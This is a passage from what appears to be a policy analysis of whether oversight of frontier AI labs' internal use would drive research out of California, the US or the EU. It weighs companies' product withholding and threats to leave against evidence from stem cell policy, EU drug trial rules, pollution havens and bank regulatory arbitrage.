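The AI Act could have influenced only Meta's decisions. The block on ChatGPT and the delay of Bard came before the EU adopted the Act, and Apple blamed a competition law. These cases therefore mostly show the effects of privacy and competition rules, which would apply to a chatbot even if the EU had not passed an AI law.

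Companies may also delay products for reasons they don't disclose. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple specialist, saw the Siri AI delay as a way to pressure the Commission. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Siri AI may simply have been unfinished, since it still lacked many languages, and that it might reach the EU in spring 2027. Neither explanation is proven, but if either is right, the law caused less of the delay than Apple claims.

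Companies withhold products outside Europe too. Apple is also withholding Siri AI from China while it deals with that country's separate requirements. When Meta tested facial recognition for verifying users' identity in 2024, it left out Texas and Illinois as well as the EU and Britain because it was still talking to regulators there, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). A company can evidently withhold a product from a single American state and keep operating as before everywhere else.

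### Threats to leave

On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that his main worry was that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety requirements. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

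OpenAI stayed in Europe. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) described itself as the first American AI company to announce that it would sign the AI Act's Code of Practice. By that December, both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for more office space in Dublin, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). If Altman had carried out his threat, European customers would have lost ChatGPT, but OpenAI's research would have continued where it was, because its main research base was in San Francisco.

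The warnings about California's SB 1047 came closer to a threat of relocation. In August 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced it, that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The company also endorsed Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI did not say that it would leave. It asked instead for federal regulation, which would still have applied to it if it had moved to Texas, so its stated aim can't have been to avoid all regulation.

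Senator Scott Wiener dismissed the claim that companies would flee as a "tired argument", because the bill would have covered any business that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters (Fortune, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, so nobody learned whether the engineers would have left. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight.

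A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of California. They were responding to scrutiny of OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, not to AI law. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions had asked the state's attorney general to check whether the plan broke charity law. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California* reports that a $19 billion funding deal depended on the restructuring. Delaware was also reviewing the plan, so leaving California would not have ended all regulatory review. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no active plans to move. In October it signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General that kept its nonprofit parent in control of the new company.

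These episodes don't show what OpenAI would have done if officials had refused to compromise, so they don't establish that threats to leave are bluffs. Each threat came while officials were still deciding, and each time OpenAI could accept the outcome. The final AI Act gave general-purpose models their own set of duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. SB 1047 never became law, and California's attorney general accepted the restructuring with conditions. If the warnings helped bring about any of these results, they worked without OpenAI having to act on them.

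### California since January 2026

SB 53 is a better test than any of the threats because it covers internal use directly and has been in force since January 2026. The two leading labs in San Francisco have expanded there since. In February Anthropic signed one of the largest leases in the city's history, for two whole buildings with 484,000 square feet of offices, according to GlobeSt's *Anthropic signs for 484K SF at Blackstone JV San Francisco buildings* (2026). In March OpenAI subleased about 280,000 square feet more, taking its total in the city past a million, according to The Real Deal's *OpenAI inks another Mission Bay lease* (2026).

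Anthropic's office space reached roughly a million square feet in April. It was taking some of that space only until it could move into its new headquarters in 2027, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic signs another San Francisco office lease* (2026). By August AI companies occupied 8.5 million square feet, about a tenth of San Francisco's office space, and the amount they occupied had grown nearly 700 per cent since 2022, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account For 10% Of San Francisco’s Office Space* (2026).

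These figures are evidence against the claim that any regulation of frontier AI will drive labs away, but SB 53 may still have affected where companies put their research. Leases take time to negotiate, so companies may have planned some of them before the law took effect. Offices also hold salespeople and lawyers, and none of the reports separates them from researchers.

SB 53 also imposes such light duties that a departure would have been surprising. In the worked example given earlier, even a broader set of duties, with embedded evaluators and outside testing, would cost Anthropic only about 0.07 per cent of its revenue, too little to make a company move its researchers. A month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener himself thought it too soon to judge how well the law worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Even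 most of a year is a short time for a company to decide to move a laboratory.

### Companies that did move

Some technology companies have left California for reasons other than AI rules. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X to Texas, citing a state law governing what schools must tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. The following month he endorsed SB 1047, although it might have covered his own AI company.

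Chinese-founded companies are a closer comparison. In 2025 the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and laid off many of its staff in China. Press reports linked the move to the company's wish to sell abroad and to American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, since an American venture capital firm had just backed it. Manus ran on other companies' models, so this was not a frontier lab moving its research, but it shows that a small AI company can relocate within months if its funding and customers depend on it.

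Larger Chinese companies have instead stayed in China and moved computing abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China.

Of all these cases, Chinese labs' training abroad most supports the fear of relocation. The controls denied the labs chips they needed, so they used chips in other countries. An American cap on research compute might have the same effect if it covered only chips inside the United States, because a lab could rent chips abroad and keep its researchers in San Francisco. A cap on the company's compute worldwide would prevent this. Reporting requirements and embedded evaluators don't limit access to chips, so the Chinese example gives little reason to expect labs to move because of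 them.

### Why a geofence can't avoid a rule on internal use

A company can avoid a rule on product sales by not selling the product, but withholding a model from customers doesn't help it avoid a rule on in-house use. Suppose a country required a 60-day wait before a new model could help build the next one. A lab there would have to wait even if it refused to sell the model to anyone in the country. It could avoid the rule only by moving the work elsewhere or not doing it.

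| When the duty applies | How a company can avoid it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| When it offers a product in the territory | Withhold the product there | Sales of that product there |
| When it does in-house work in the territory | Move the work, or stop it | Staff, time and possibly the research itself |
| When it does business in the territory, even if the in-house work is elsewhere | Leave the market and move any work done there | All its sales there, as well as the costs of moving |

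The last row resembles the approach Wiener described for SB 1047. Under a federal law written that way, a lab that moved from San Francisco to Vancouver would still have to comply as long as it had American customers, although officials might find the lab harder to inspect.

Withholding a product is also far cheaper than moving. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in a region and withholds everything it sells there for four months. It loses about 7 per cent of one year's revenue, but its researchers keep working and it can reverse the decision in a day. Most actual cases cost much less because they involved one product or feature. If moving a lab interrupted research for the same four months, every later model would be late in every market. A company's willingness to withhold products therefore does not show that it would move its research.

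That weakens the opponents' use of the European cases, but the lack of relocations shouldn't reassure supporters much either. When Apple or Meta disliked a European rule, it could withhold a product instead of moving. A strict rule on internal use would remove that easier option. The 2023–2026 record therefore can't settle how a lab would respond to a waiting period or a blocking power, because no lab has had to choose between obeying such a rule and leaving.

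The record is more useful for light oversight, though still thin. It consists of a few companies and a handful of rules, most of them about subjects other than internal use. SB 53 is the main exception, and the labs it covers have grown in California. The lease of an entire 25-storey tower there suggests that they have not begun to leave because of the law's quarterly summaries.

Still, a lab could shift research abroad without closing anything. For example, a lab with 1,000 researchers, all in California, could triple in size and put 1,500 of its 2,000 new posts in another country. Its Californian staff would grow by half, but California's share of its researchers would fall from 100 per cent to 50. Detecting such a shift would require detailed figures on where each lab employs its researchers and runs its experiments, which the companies don't publish.

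Known expansion elsewhere doesn't yet look like an escape from regulation. In January 2026 Anthropic was seeking 250,000 to 450,000 square feet in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026). The month before, New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, which has almost the same duties on internal use as California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted more room in Dublin, where the EU AI Act applies.

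## Did research move abroad when other fields were regulated?

Biologists, drug companies and software makers have all faced rules that restricted their work. Some moved it abroad, but many others stayed and found other funding, changed subject or took on a foreign partner. The best-measured cases are an American limit on funding for stem cell research and a European directive on drug trials, because both left public records that researchers could count.

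### Stem cells: a funding limit and some bans

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but scientists destroy embryos to obtain them. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves) but not on new ones. The policy lasted until March 2009. It restricted only federal funding, so states, companies and donors could still pay for research on new lines. But scientists who also had federal grants had to do that research in a separate laboratory from their federally funded work.

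*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how far American research fell behind. It takes 16 important papers from before Bush's policy and counts the later papers that cited them each year, in the United States and elsewhere. A fall in the American share might only mean that science was growing faster in other countries, so the study does the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998, largely in the United States, and the policy didn't apply to it.

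Suppose stem cell research and RNA interference each began with one American paper for every foreign one. A few years later, the ratio is 0.4 for stem cells and 0.8 for RNA interference. If the stem cell ratio would also have been 0.8 without the policy, the policy halved it, so the estimated loss is 50 per cent. The actual calculation also allows for the age of each paper and how often scientists usually cite it.

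| Period | American follow-on research, compared with what RNA interference would predict |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower on average |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear gap |

The policy can explain little of the 2001 decline, because papers in this field appeared six months to a year after the work began. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election, when the new administration put applications for federal grants on hold. Scientists may therefore have held off on research before they knew what the rule would be.

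The estimated loss depends on the comparison. When the comparison is with research on animal and adult stem cells, the American shortfall is clear only in 2002 and 2003. The comparison with RNA interference may overstate the loss, because American labs did an unusually large share of that research. Alternatively, the comparison with other stem cell research may understate the loss, because the policy also discouraged that work, which many of the same labs did. The second explanation seems more likely, because a third comparison, with papers from the same issues of the same journals, gives results close to those for RNA interference.

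Rich universities recovered first. Output at the top 25 universities fell by about a third on average, compared with 46 per cent at other American institutions. Output at the top 25 almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

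The loss almost disappears over the decade as a whole. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and compared each country's share of them with its share of papers in two other fields.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
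|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies are compatible because the worst American shortfall came when the field was producing few papers, so it hardly affects the total for the decade. American scientists did somewhat worse at deriving new cell lines, the work that Bush refused to fund, than at other research on these cells. Research also shifted within the country. States spent $250 million on the field in 2007, and California came to produce 30 per cent of the American papers.

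The ten countries that restricted the research by law, including Germany, Italy and Japan, published less than half as much as their strength in the other two fields would predict. Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, Vakili and colleagues call Japan restrictive, while Furman and colleagues list it among the more permissive countries. But even without Japan, the group's share of publications is only about 7 per cent for embryonic stem cells, against 15 to 19 per cent for the other fields. Public opinion may have contributed too, since countries where many people object to the research are more likely to ban it and less likely to fund it.

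### Did the scientists leave?

Aaron Levine, then at Princeton, surveyed American scientists for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes him as saying that leaders of stem cell labs were 5.3 times as likely as their peers in other biomedical fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the previous year. About 12 per cent had offers both from abroad and from within the country. But not everyone who gets an offer moves, and a fashionable field attracts offers whatever the law is. Many of the offers also came from within the United States. California accounted for nearly 34 per cent of the offers to stem cell scientists, compared with 11 per cent of those to other biomedical researchers.

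Published papers list their authors' employers, so they show which researchers moved. Among human embryonic stem cell researchers who changed city, the share leaving the United States rose briefly in 2003, but too little to rule out chance, and soon fell back. In November 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. The share of these researchers moving to California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006. The federal limit therefore seems to have led more scientists to move to Californian universities than to foreign ones.

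Other surveys suggest why. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* found that stem cell scientists strongly preferred states with permissive policies, and they could escape the limit by moving to one of those states instead of emigrating. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive laws also made foreign countries more attractive, but that among scientists in the United States, China appealed mainly to those of Chinese origin.

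Some researchers simply did less. Fred Gage, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was "limiting my effort in this field" because raising private money and running a second lab took so much time. But new American groups kept joining the field. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found 132 papers that used human embryonic stem cells up to the end of 2004, with American output significantly behind foreign output after 2002. Of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004, however, 32 were American, and the study found no difference in the rate at which American and foreign institutions entered the field.

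### Drug trials: from notification to approval

The EU adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001 and required member states to apply it by May 2004. Under the directive, researchers needed an ethics review and a national authority's approval before they could enrol a patient, as Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles (2006) explain in *The Clinical Trials Directive*. They also had to meet manufacturing standards and report changes to the trial. Previously, Germany had only required researchers to notify the authorities, and Britain had required neither approval nor notification for trials on healthy volunteers.

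The new system was slow and expensive. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012), companies needed roughly twice as many staff to handle approvals, and administrative costs for universities and other non-commercial researchers also roughly doubled. Insurance fees for companies rose by 800 per cent, and the average delay before a trial could start rose by 90 per cent to 152 days. The Commission had little reason to exaggerate the costs of its own law, although it also wanted support for the replacement it was proposing.

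The memorandum's best-known figure, a 25 per cent fall in applications between 2007 and 2011, is weaker evidence because 2007 was the peak and came three years after the directive took effect. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) gives 3,969 new trials for 2005 and 5,028 for 2007. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, put the 2011 figure at 3,800, only slightly below 2005. Part of the rise from 2005 to 2007 came from better records, because the database had no early entries for some countries, including Poland. The 2011 total is also uncertain. The European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the “Clinical Trials Directive” 2001/20/EC* (2012) puts it at 3,490, which would be a fall of 31 per cent from 2007. The EU has no comparable total from before 2004, so nobody can say how many trials it lost overall because of the directive.

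Hartmann avoided that problem by collecting national figures for 2001 to 2009 from six large countries. The table compares average yearly applications in the three years before each country applied the directive and the three years after.

| Country | All trials | Universities and other non-commercial sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,248 → 832 | 592 → 256 |
| France | 1,165 → 973 | 310 → 247 |
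| Netherlands | 697 → 597 | 292 → 246 |
| Germany | 1,497 → 1,428 | 197 → 259 (the first figure is an estimate) |
| Spain | 576 → 626 | 130 → 104 |
| Italy | 587 → 744 | 153 → 260 |

British academic trials fell by more than half, while commercial ones fell by only 12 per cent. Italy applied the same directive, but its academic trials rose by 70 per cent. The Italian government had waived fees for non-commercial trials and put a levy on drug companies' promotional spending to fund independent research. The directive may still have hindered research in Italy, but the rise shows that government support could more than make up for the burden.

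Academic researchers couldn't easily move a trial abroad because their patients were in the hospitals where they worked, so they ran fewer trials. Europe's largest independent cancer research network started 63 per cent fewer trials while its costs rose by 85 per cent, according to *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations*. *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* reports that Finnish trials without a commercial sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010.

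Some doctors changed the type of study they did. Germany's society for childhood cancer had 33 open trials comparing treatments in 2002 and two in 2017. Over the same period, its registries, which record how patients fare without assigning them a treatment, rose from one to 28. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* gives these figures, and adds that German regulators' own counts barely support the Commission's figure of a 25 per cent fall. Drug trials in childhood cancer increased over the same years, according to *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*. The loss was therefore mainly in research without company backing.

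### Did drug companies go to cheaper countries?

Companies were much freer to leave than doctors were, and *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* reports that they were expected to move their trials to less developed countries, but at first they didn't. A study for the Commission, which Hartmann describes, found that applications for commercial trials across the EU rose by 10.5 per cent between 2003 and 2007. That figure counts a trial once for each country it runs in, so a few large international trials could account for much of the rise. Even so, a rise would be unlikely if companies were moving their trials out of the EU in large numbers.

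Europe's share of commercial trials did fall later, from 22 per cent in 2013 to 12 per cent in 2023, while the number of trials worldwide grew by 38 per cent, according to *60,000 fewer clinical trial places for Europeans*, from the European drug industry's trade body, EFPIA. If both figures cover the same trials, the number in Europe fell by about a quarter. The directive probably caused only part of this decline. Most of the decline happened ten years or more after the directive took effect, and the EU began replacing it with a simpler regulation in January 2022.

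China gained the most. Its share of clinical trials doubled to about 18 per cent between 2018 and 2023, according to pharmaphorum's *Europe's share of clinical trials falling, with China rising*. But EFPIA's *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* reports that many of China's late-stage trials are run to win approval in that country, so they would never have taken place in Europe. The same document tentatively links China's gains in early-stage trials to friendlier rules and funding, and Europe may therefore have lost some early-stage work to a country with lighter regulation.

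Cheap labour can't be the whole explanation either. Hartmann found that applications grew by about 7 per cent a year in the United States, where trials are expensive, while they fell in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Rapid growth in Asia would have reduced Europe's share whatever the EU did, but the American comparison suggests that Europe also had its own problems. A rule that adds 72 days to every trial is plausibly one of them.

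### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared they might create a dangerous microbe, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the researchers it funded. That July the city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. A board of local residents heard evidence from both sides and concluded that the work could go ahead with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the federal guidelines binding on everyone in the city and set up a local biohazards committee.

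The seven-month moratorium sent some work elsewhere. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young Harvard biologist, moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and came back when the ban ended. A 1978 paper with her as lead author reported making proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, in bacteria. Federal guidelines required a laboratory of the highest security level for work with the human insulin gene, so in September 1978 a team of her Harvard colleagues flew to Porton Down, a former germ warfare centre in England. Their samples had been contaminated, and they came home with a rat gene instead of the human one. Genentech, a start-up near San Francisco, had already made human insulin using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't restrict. So the rules may have helped decide which team made human insulin first, but both teams were American.

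Cambridge later became one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world. Biogen, which a Harvard and an MIT professor had helped to found in Geneva in 1978, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982, and the Swiss drug company Novartis chose the city for its global research headquarters in 2002. Supporters of regulation often give the ordinance some of the credit. Their argument is reasonable because the federal guidelines did not bind private companies, and a company that came to Cambridge knew which rules it would have to follow and that the town had already fought over the issue.

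But the cluster near San Francisco grew just as well without a similar fight in Genentech's home town. Both places had outstanding universities and plenty of venture capital, which probably mattered far more than local rules. Cambridge is good evidence that a short moratorium followed by clear rules did no lasting harm, but it is much harder to tell from one city whether the rules helped.

### When work did move

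Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, Germany, is the best-known case of a scientist who emigrated. EU law allows experiments on monkeys only for certain purposes and with prior approval. In 2014 activists published undercover film from his laboratory, and he and his staff then received threats. He stopped his work on monkeys there, and prosecutors later charged him with mistreating animals, though the case never reached a verdict. In 2020 he announced he was moving to a new centre in Shanghai, which could offer him far more monkeys than any European institute. Part of his team went too. The law was one reason among several, and he might have stayed under it if the public and his employer had supported him more.

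BASF, the German chemical company, announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof to Raleigh, North Carolina. It planned to cut about 140 jobs in Europe and stop developing genetically modified crops solely for European farmers. European regulators had taken more than 13 years to approve its modified potato, and BASF said it was moving because too many consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. It was also following its customers, most of whom were in the Americas. Even this move was partial, since BASF kept research sites in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium.

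Mitochondrial replacement is a fertility treatment that moves the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg, so that her child doesn't inherit certain diseases. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it, which amounts to a ban. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, and his team did the laboratory work in New York, and only the transfer of the embryo to the mother took place in Mexico. A boy was born in April 2016. Britain legalised the treatment in 2015 but requires a licence and approval of each case. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births.

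In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, although Americans could develop and use it freely at home. Some companies that wanted to sell it to foreign customers had it written outside the country. In 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a stake. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two local programmers who had already written a widely used encryption library. American engineers couldn't freely advise the new team or move there to join it, because the controls also covered technical help. The US government relaxed the rules in January 2000, partly because foreign products had made them ineffective.

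### People, projects or new investment?

| Case | Type of rule | What went abroad |
|---|---|---|
| US stem cell policy | Limit on federal funding | Some shared projects, few people |
| Restrictive stem cell laws | Bans on some or all of the research | A large share of the field grew elsewhere |
| EU drug trials | Approval before each trial | Few trials at first, possibly some early-stage ones later |
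| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Short moratorium, then safety review | Almost nothing lasting |
| Monkey research in Germany | Restrictions, plus public hostility | One leading scientist and part of his team |
| BASF's modified crops | Slow approvals, little demand | A headquarters and new investment |
| Mitochondrial replacement | Effective ban | One step of the procedure |
| Encryption | Export controls | New development by foreign staff |

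Bans and funding limits moved more research abroad than safety review did. The stem cell data show this best, because a funding limit can be compared with legal bans in the same field and years. Approval rules moved more than safety review but less than bans and funding limits. The EU directive reduced academic research considerably, but little of it reappeared in other countries, so a government that considers only relocation would miss most of this loss.

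People moved least, because scientists have families, patients, colleagues and pensions, and those who objected to a rule could usually try something easier first. New investment moved more readily because a company could leave its existing staff where they were, as with RSA's Australian team.

These cases can't show how often regulation drives research away. Logothetis and BASF are well known because they left, while laboratories that complied and stayed get little attention. The stem cell and drug trial studies are more reliable because they count everyone in the field. Reporting duties barely appear in the table, perhaps because hardly any researchers have left because of them.

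### How far this applies to frontier AI

Bush's policy has no close equivalent in AI, because frontier labs don't depend on federal grants. American stem cell research recovered after 2003 because donors, states and foreign partners could fund work that the federal government wouldn't. A waiting period or a blocking power would bind an AI lab whoever funded its research, as the stem cell bans did, so the American recovery is poor evidence that AI research would survive heavy oversight equally well.

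AI research also moves much faster. American stem cell research took about six years to catch up, and the loss is barely visible in a ten-year total. If the US lead in AI is four to eight months, two or three bad years could erase that lead, even if American labs later recovered completely. An extra 72 days is a small part of the roughly ten years it takes to develop a new drug, but it is more than half of a four-month lead.

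Frontier AI research also costs far more than stem cell research. Harvard's $50 million was enough to restart a field in which a good laboratory needs a few dozen people and some incubators, whereas a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that wanted to repeat RSA's Australian solution would need access to an enormous supply of chips as well as a few talented programmers. A whole AI lab should therefore be harder to move than a stem cell group, though this matters less for small teams that work on methods.

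Economists could measure what happened to stem cell research because scientists publish their results and list their employers, but AI companies publish little about their in-house work. Writing papers with colleagues in Israel or Britain helped American biologists most, but frontier labs keep their work secret and are very unlikely to share their best methods with foreign competitors.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas Owen-Smith and McCormick counted 97 organisations in stem cell research by the end of 2004. The departure of any one of those 97 would have changed little, but if one of the top three AI companies left the United States, the country would lose about a third of its leading labs. Averages over hundreds of biologists are also no basis for predicting what the head of one company will decide.

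## When do rules make companies relocate?

In economic terms, a company that moves to escape a rule pays to leave and gets laxer rules in return. It should go if the saving from those rules exceeds the cost of moving plus whatever it loses by leaving. As an inequality, it moves if

S × T > M + (L × T)

S is the company's yearly savings under the laxer rules, and T is the number of years it expects the difference in rules to last. M is the one-off cost of moving. L is the company's yearly loss from being in the new location, for instance because good employees refused to move.

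Suppose moving a lab costs $3 billion upfront and $500 million a year afterwards, and the lab expects the difference in rules to last five years. The light rule costs $50 million a year, as in the earlier example. The heavy rule delays new models enough to cost $2 billion a year in profit. All of these figures except the $50 million are illustrative.

| Over five years | Light rule | Heavy rule |
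|---|---|---|
| Saving from laxer rules | $0.25 billion | $10 billion |
| One-off cost of moving | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Losses from being elsewhere | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Net result of moving | Loses $5.25 billion | Gains $4.5 billion |

The lab would stay under the light rule and leave under the heavy one. If a rule cost it $1.1 billion a year, it would be indifferent between staying and moving. Under the heavy rule, it would gain $1.5 billion for each year abroad, so it would need two years to recover the cost of moving. It would stay if it expected the other country to adopt the same rule in less than two years.

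A company choosing where to put a new laboratory faces almost no relocation costs, because it has to build the laboratory somewhere. This helps explain why, in other regulated fields, new investment moved abroad more readily than people did.

### Pollution rules

Economists have tested this reasoning most thoroughly on factories. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting production towards places with lax ones. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, when American companies' spending on pollution control was rising fast.

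A simple comparison of industries is misleading. America's net imports from Mexico were, if anything, higher in industries with low pollution costs, while Canada, which presumably had tight rules, supplied the goods from polluting industries. This was probably because Mexico had cheap labour and Canada had natural resources. Levinson and Taylor therefore looked at how each industry changed over time. They also corrected for the fact that when an industry's dirtiest producers go abroad, the average pollution cost of those that remain falls, which can make a rule that drove production out look cheap.

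After these corrections, a 1 per cent rise in an industry's pollution costs increased its net imports from Mexico by 0.4 per cent and from Canada by 0.6 per cent. For the average industry, higher pollution costs accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade with the two countries. The effect may have been much larger for the 20 industries whose costs rose most. A simpler version of the estimate implies that each had about $300 million a year in extra net imports from Canada, about half the growth in its trade with Canada. Levinson and Taylor warn, though, that the estimate may not hold for industries so far from the average.

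Pollution control cost these industries an average of 1.22 per cent of value added (roughly, sales minus purchased inputs), and 11.8 per cent in the smelting of metals such as copper and aluminium. Light oversight of a large AI lab would cost about 0.07 per cent of revenue. Even if the lab's value added were only a quarter of its revenue, oversight would cost about 0.3 per cent of value added, well below the average for these industries. Imports can also rise because foreign factories grow, even if no American factory moves.

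Later research mostly agrees that the effects are real but small. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed two decades of this research, including their own study of 42 countries. In that study, a 10 per cent increase in the energy price gap between two countries raised imports by 0.2 per cent, and such gaps explained only 0.01 per cent of the variation in trade. Evidence on foreign investment is mixed. In one of the clearer results, American multinationals based in counties with strict air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and foreign output by 9 per cent. More recently, Brunel and Levinson, in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found no sign that industries with high greenhouse gas emissions had moved to or from the United States since 1990.

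Averages can hide the companies that matter most here, those in "footloose" industries, which have little capital tied to one place and respond more strongly to rules than other industries do. Rules may also slow the growth of factories that stay. In American counties with strict air rules, plants that stayed open expanded less than plants elsewhere. Plants in those counties were also less likely to close, perhaps because the rules were hardest on newcomers and so protected existing plants from competition.

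Some supporters of regulation argue that strict rules make companies more competitive by forcing them to innovate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes this argument about AI and says that investment flows towards regulated markets. Evidence from pollution rules supports only part of this argument. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that environmental rules encourage clean technology, but the benefits don't seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

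### Bank lending and corporate laboratories

Money is far easier to move than a factory, so regulatory arbitrage should be strongest in banking. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It compared the growth of these flows with surveys of each country's banking rules, controlling for distance, language, wealth and legal institutions.

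Banks from strictly regulated countries expanded faster in lightly regulated ones. A bank's claims on the country with the fewest limits on what banks may do grew about 2.25 percentage points faster than its claims on the country with the most. Claims on the average country grew by 2.9 per cent a year. Large banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries where rules were light. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) found the same pattern in 916 cross-border takeovers, where buyers tended to come from countries with stronger rules than their targets' countries.

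Opponents of AI oversight could point out that even light duties affected the flow of money. When a country required clearer financial statements, its own banks expanded faster abroad and foreign banks expanded more slowly there, although some versions of the estimate are too weak to rely on. Stronger and more independent supervisors also deterred foreign banks. Disclosure and inspection might therefore also influence where an AI company invests.

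But lax rules attracted much less money to countries with weak courts or poor protection for lenders. The effect was strongest among rich countries with good institutions, which suggests companies compare rules only between places that already meet their other needs. A bank can also increase its lending abroad without moving any head office staff.

Corporate laboratories are a closer match for AI labs. Jerry and Marie Thursby surveyed more than 200 multinational companies for the National Academies' *Here or There?* (2006). They asked senior research managers about sites their companies had recently opened or planned to open. For each site, managers rated how true statements such as "There are few regulatory and/or research restrictions in this country" were, and how much each had mattered to the decision.

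| Where the site was | Managers who agreed that restrictions were few and called this important |
|---|---|
| The company's home country | 20 of 89 |
| Another developed country | 5 of 45 |

In developed countries, the quality of research staff and the protection of intellectual property mattered most. In emerging economies, the growth of the local market mattered most, and low costs mattered less than people often assume. Fewer than 30 per cent of the sites were relocations, and more of those were within the home country than abroad. Over three-quarters of the sites were part of an expansion, which is consistent with the inequality.

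Managers may not like to admit that they looked for weak rules, and most of the industries in the survey probably faced few restrictions on research anyway. The National Academies survey is therefore better evidence of ordinary choices than of how a company would respond to a rule that stopped its most important work. Even so, 20 of 89 is a substantial minority. For some companies, freedom to do research was one reason for staying at home, and a strict new rule could remove that reason.

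### Moving to the next state

A company that moves from California to Texas keeps its currency, its national market and its employees' right to work. Rules should therefore affect moves within a country more than moves abroad, and some of the pollution evidence suggests that they do. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe research that found that New York State counties under strict air pollution rules attracted 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than other counties in the state. Differences in pollution rules between states had no consistent effect on where companies built new plants, perhaps because states differ in many other ways.

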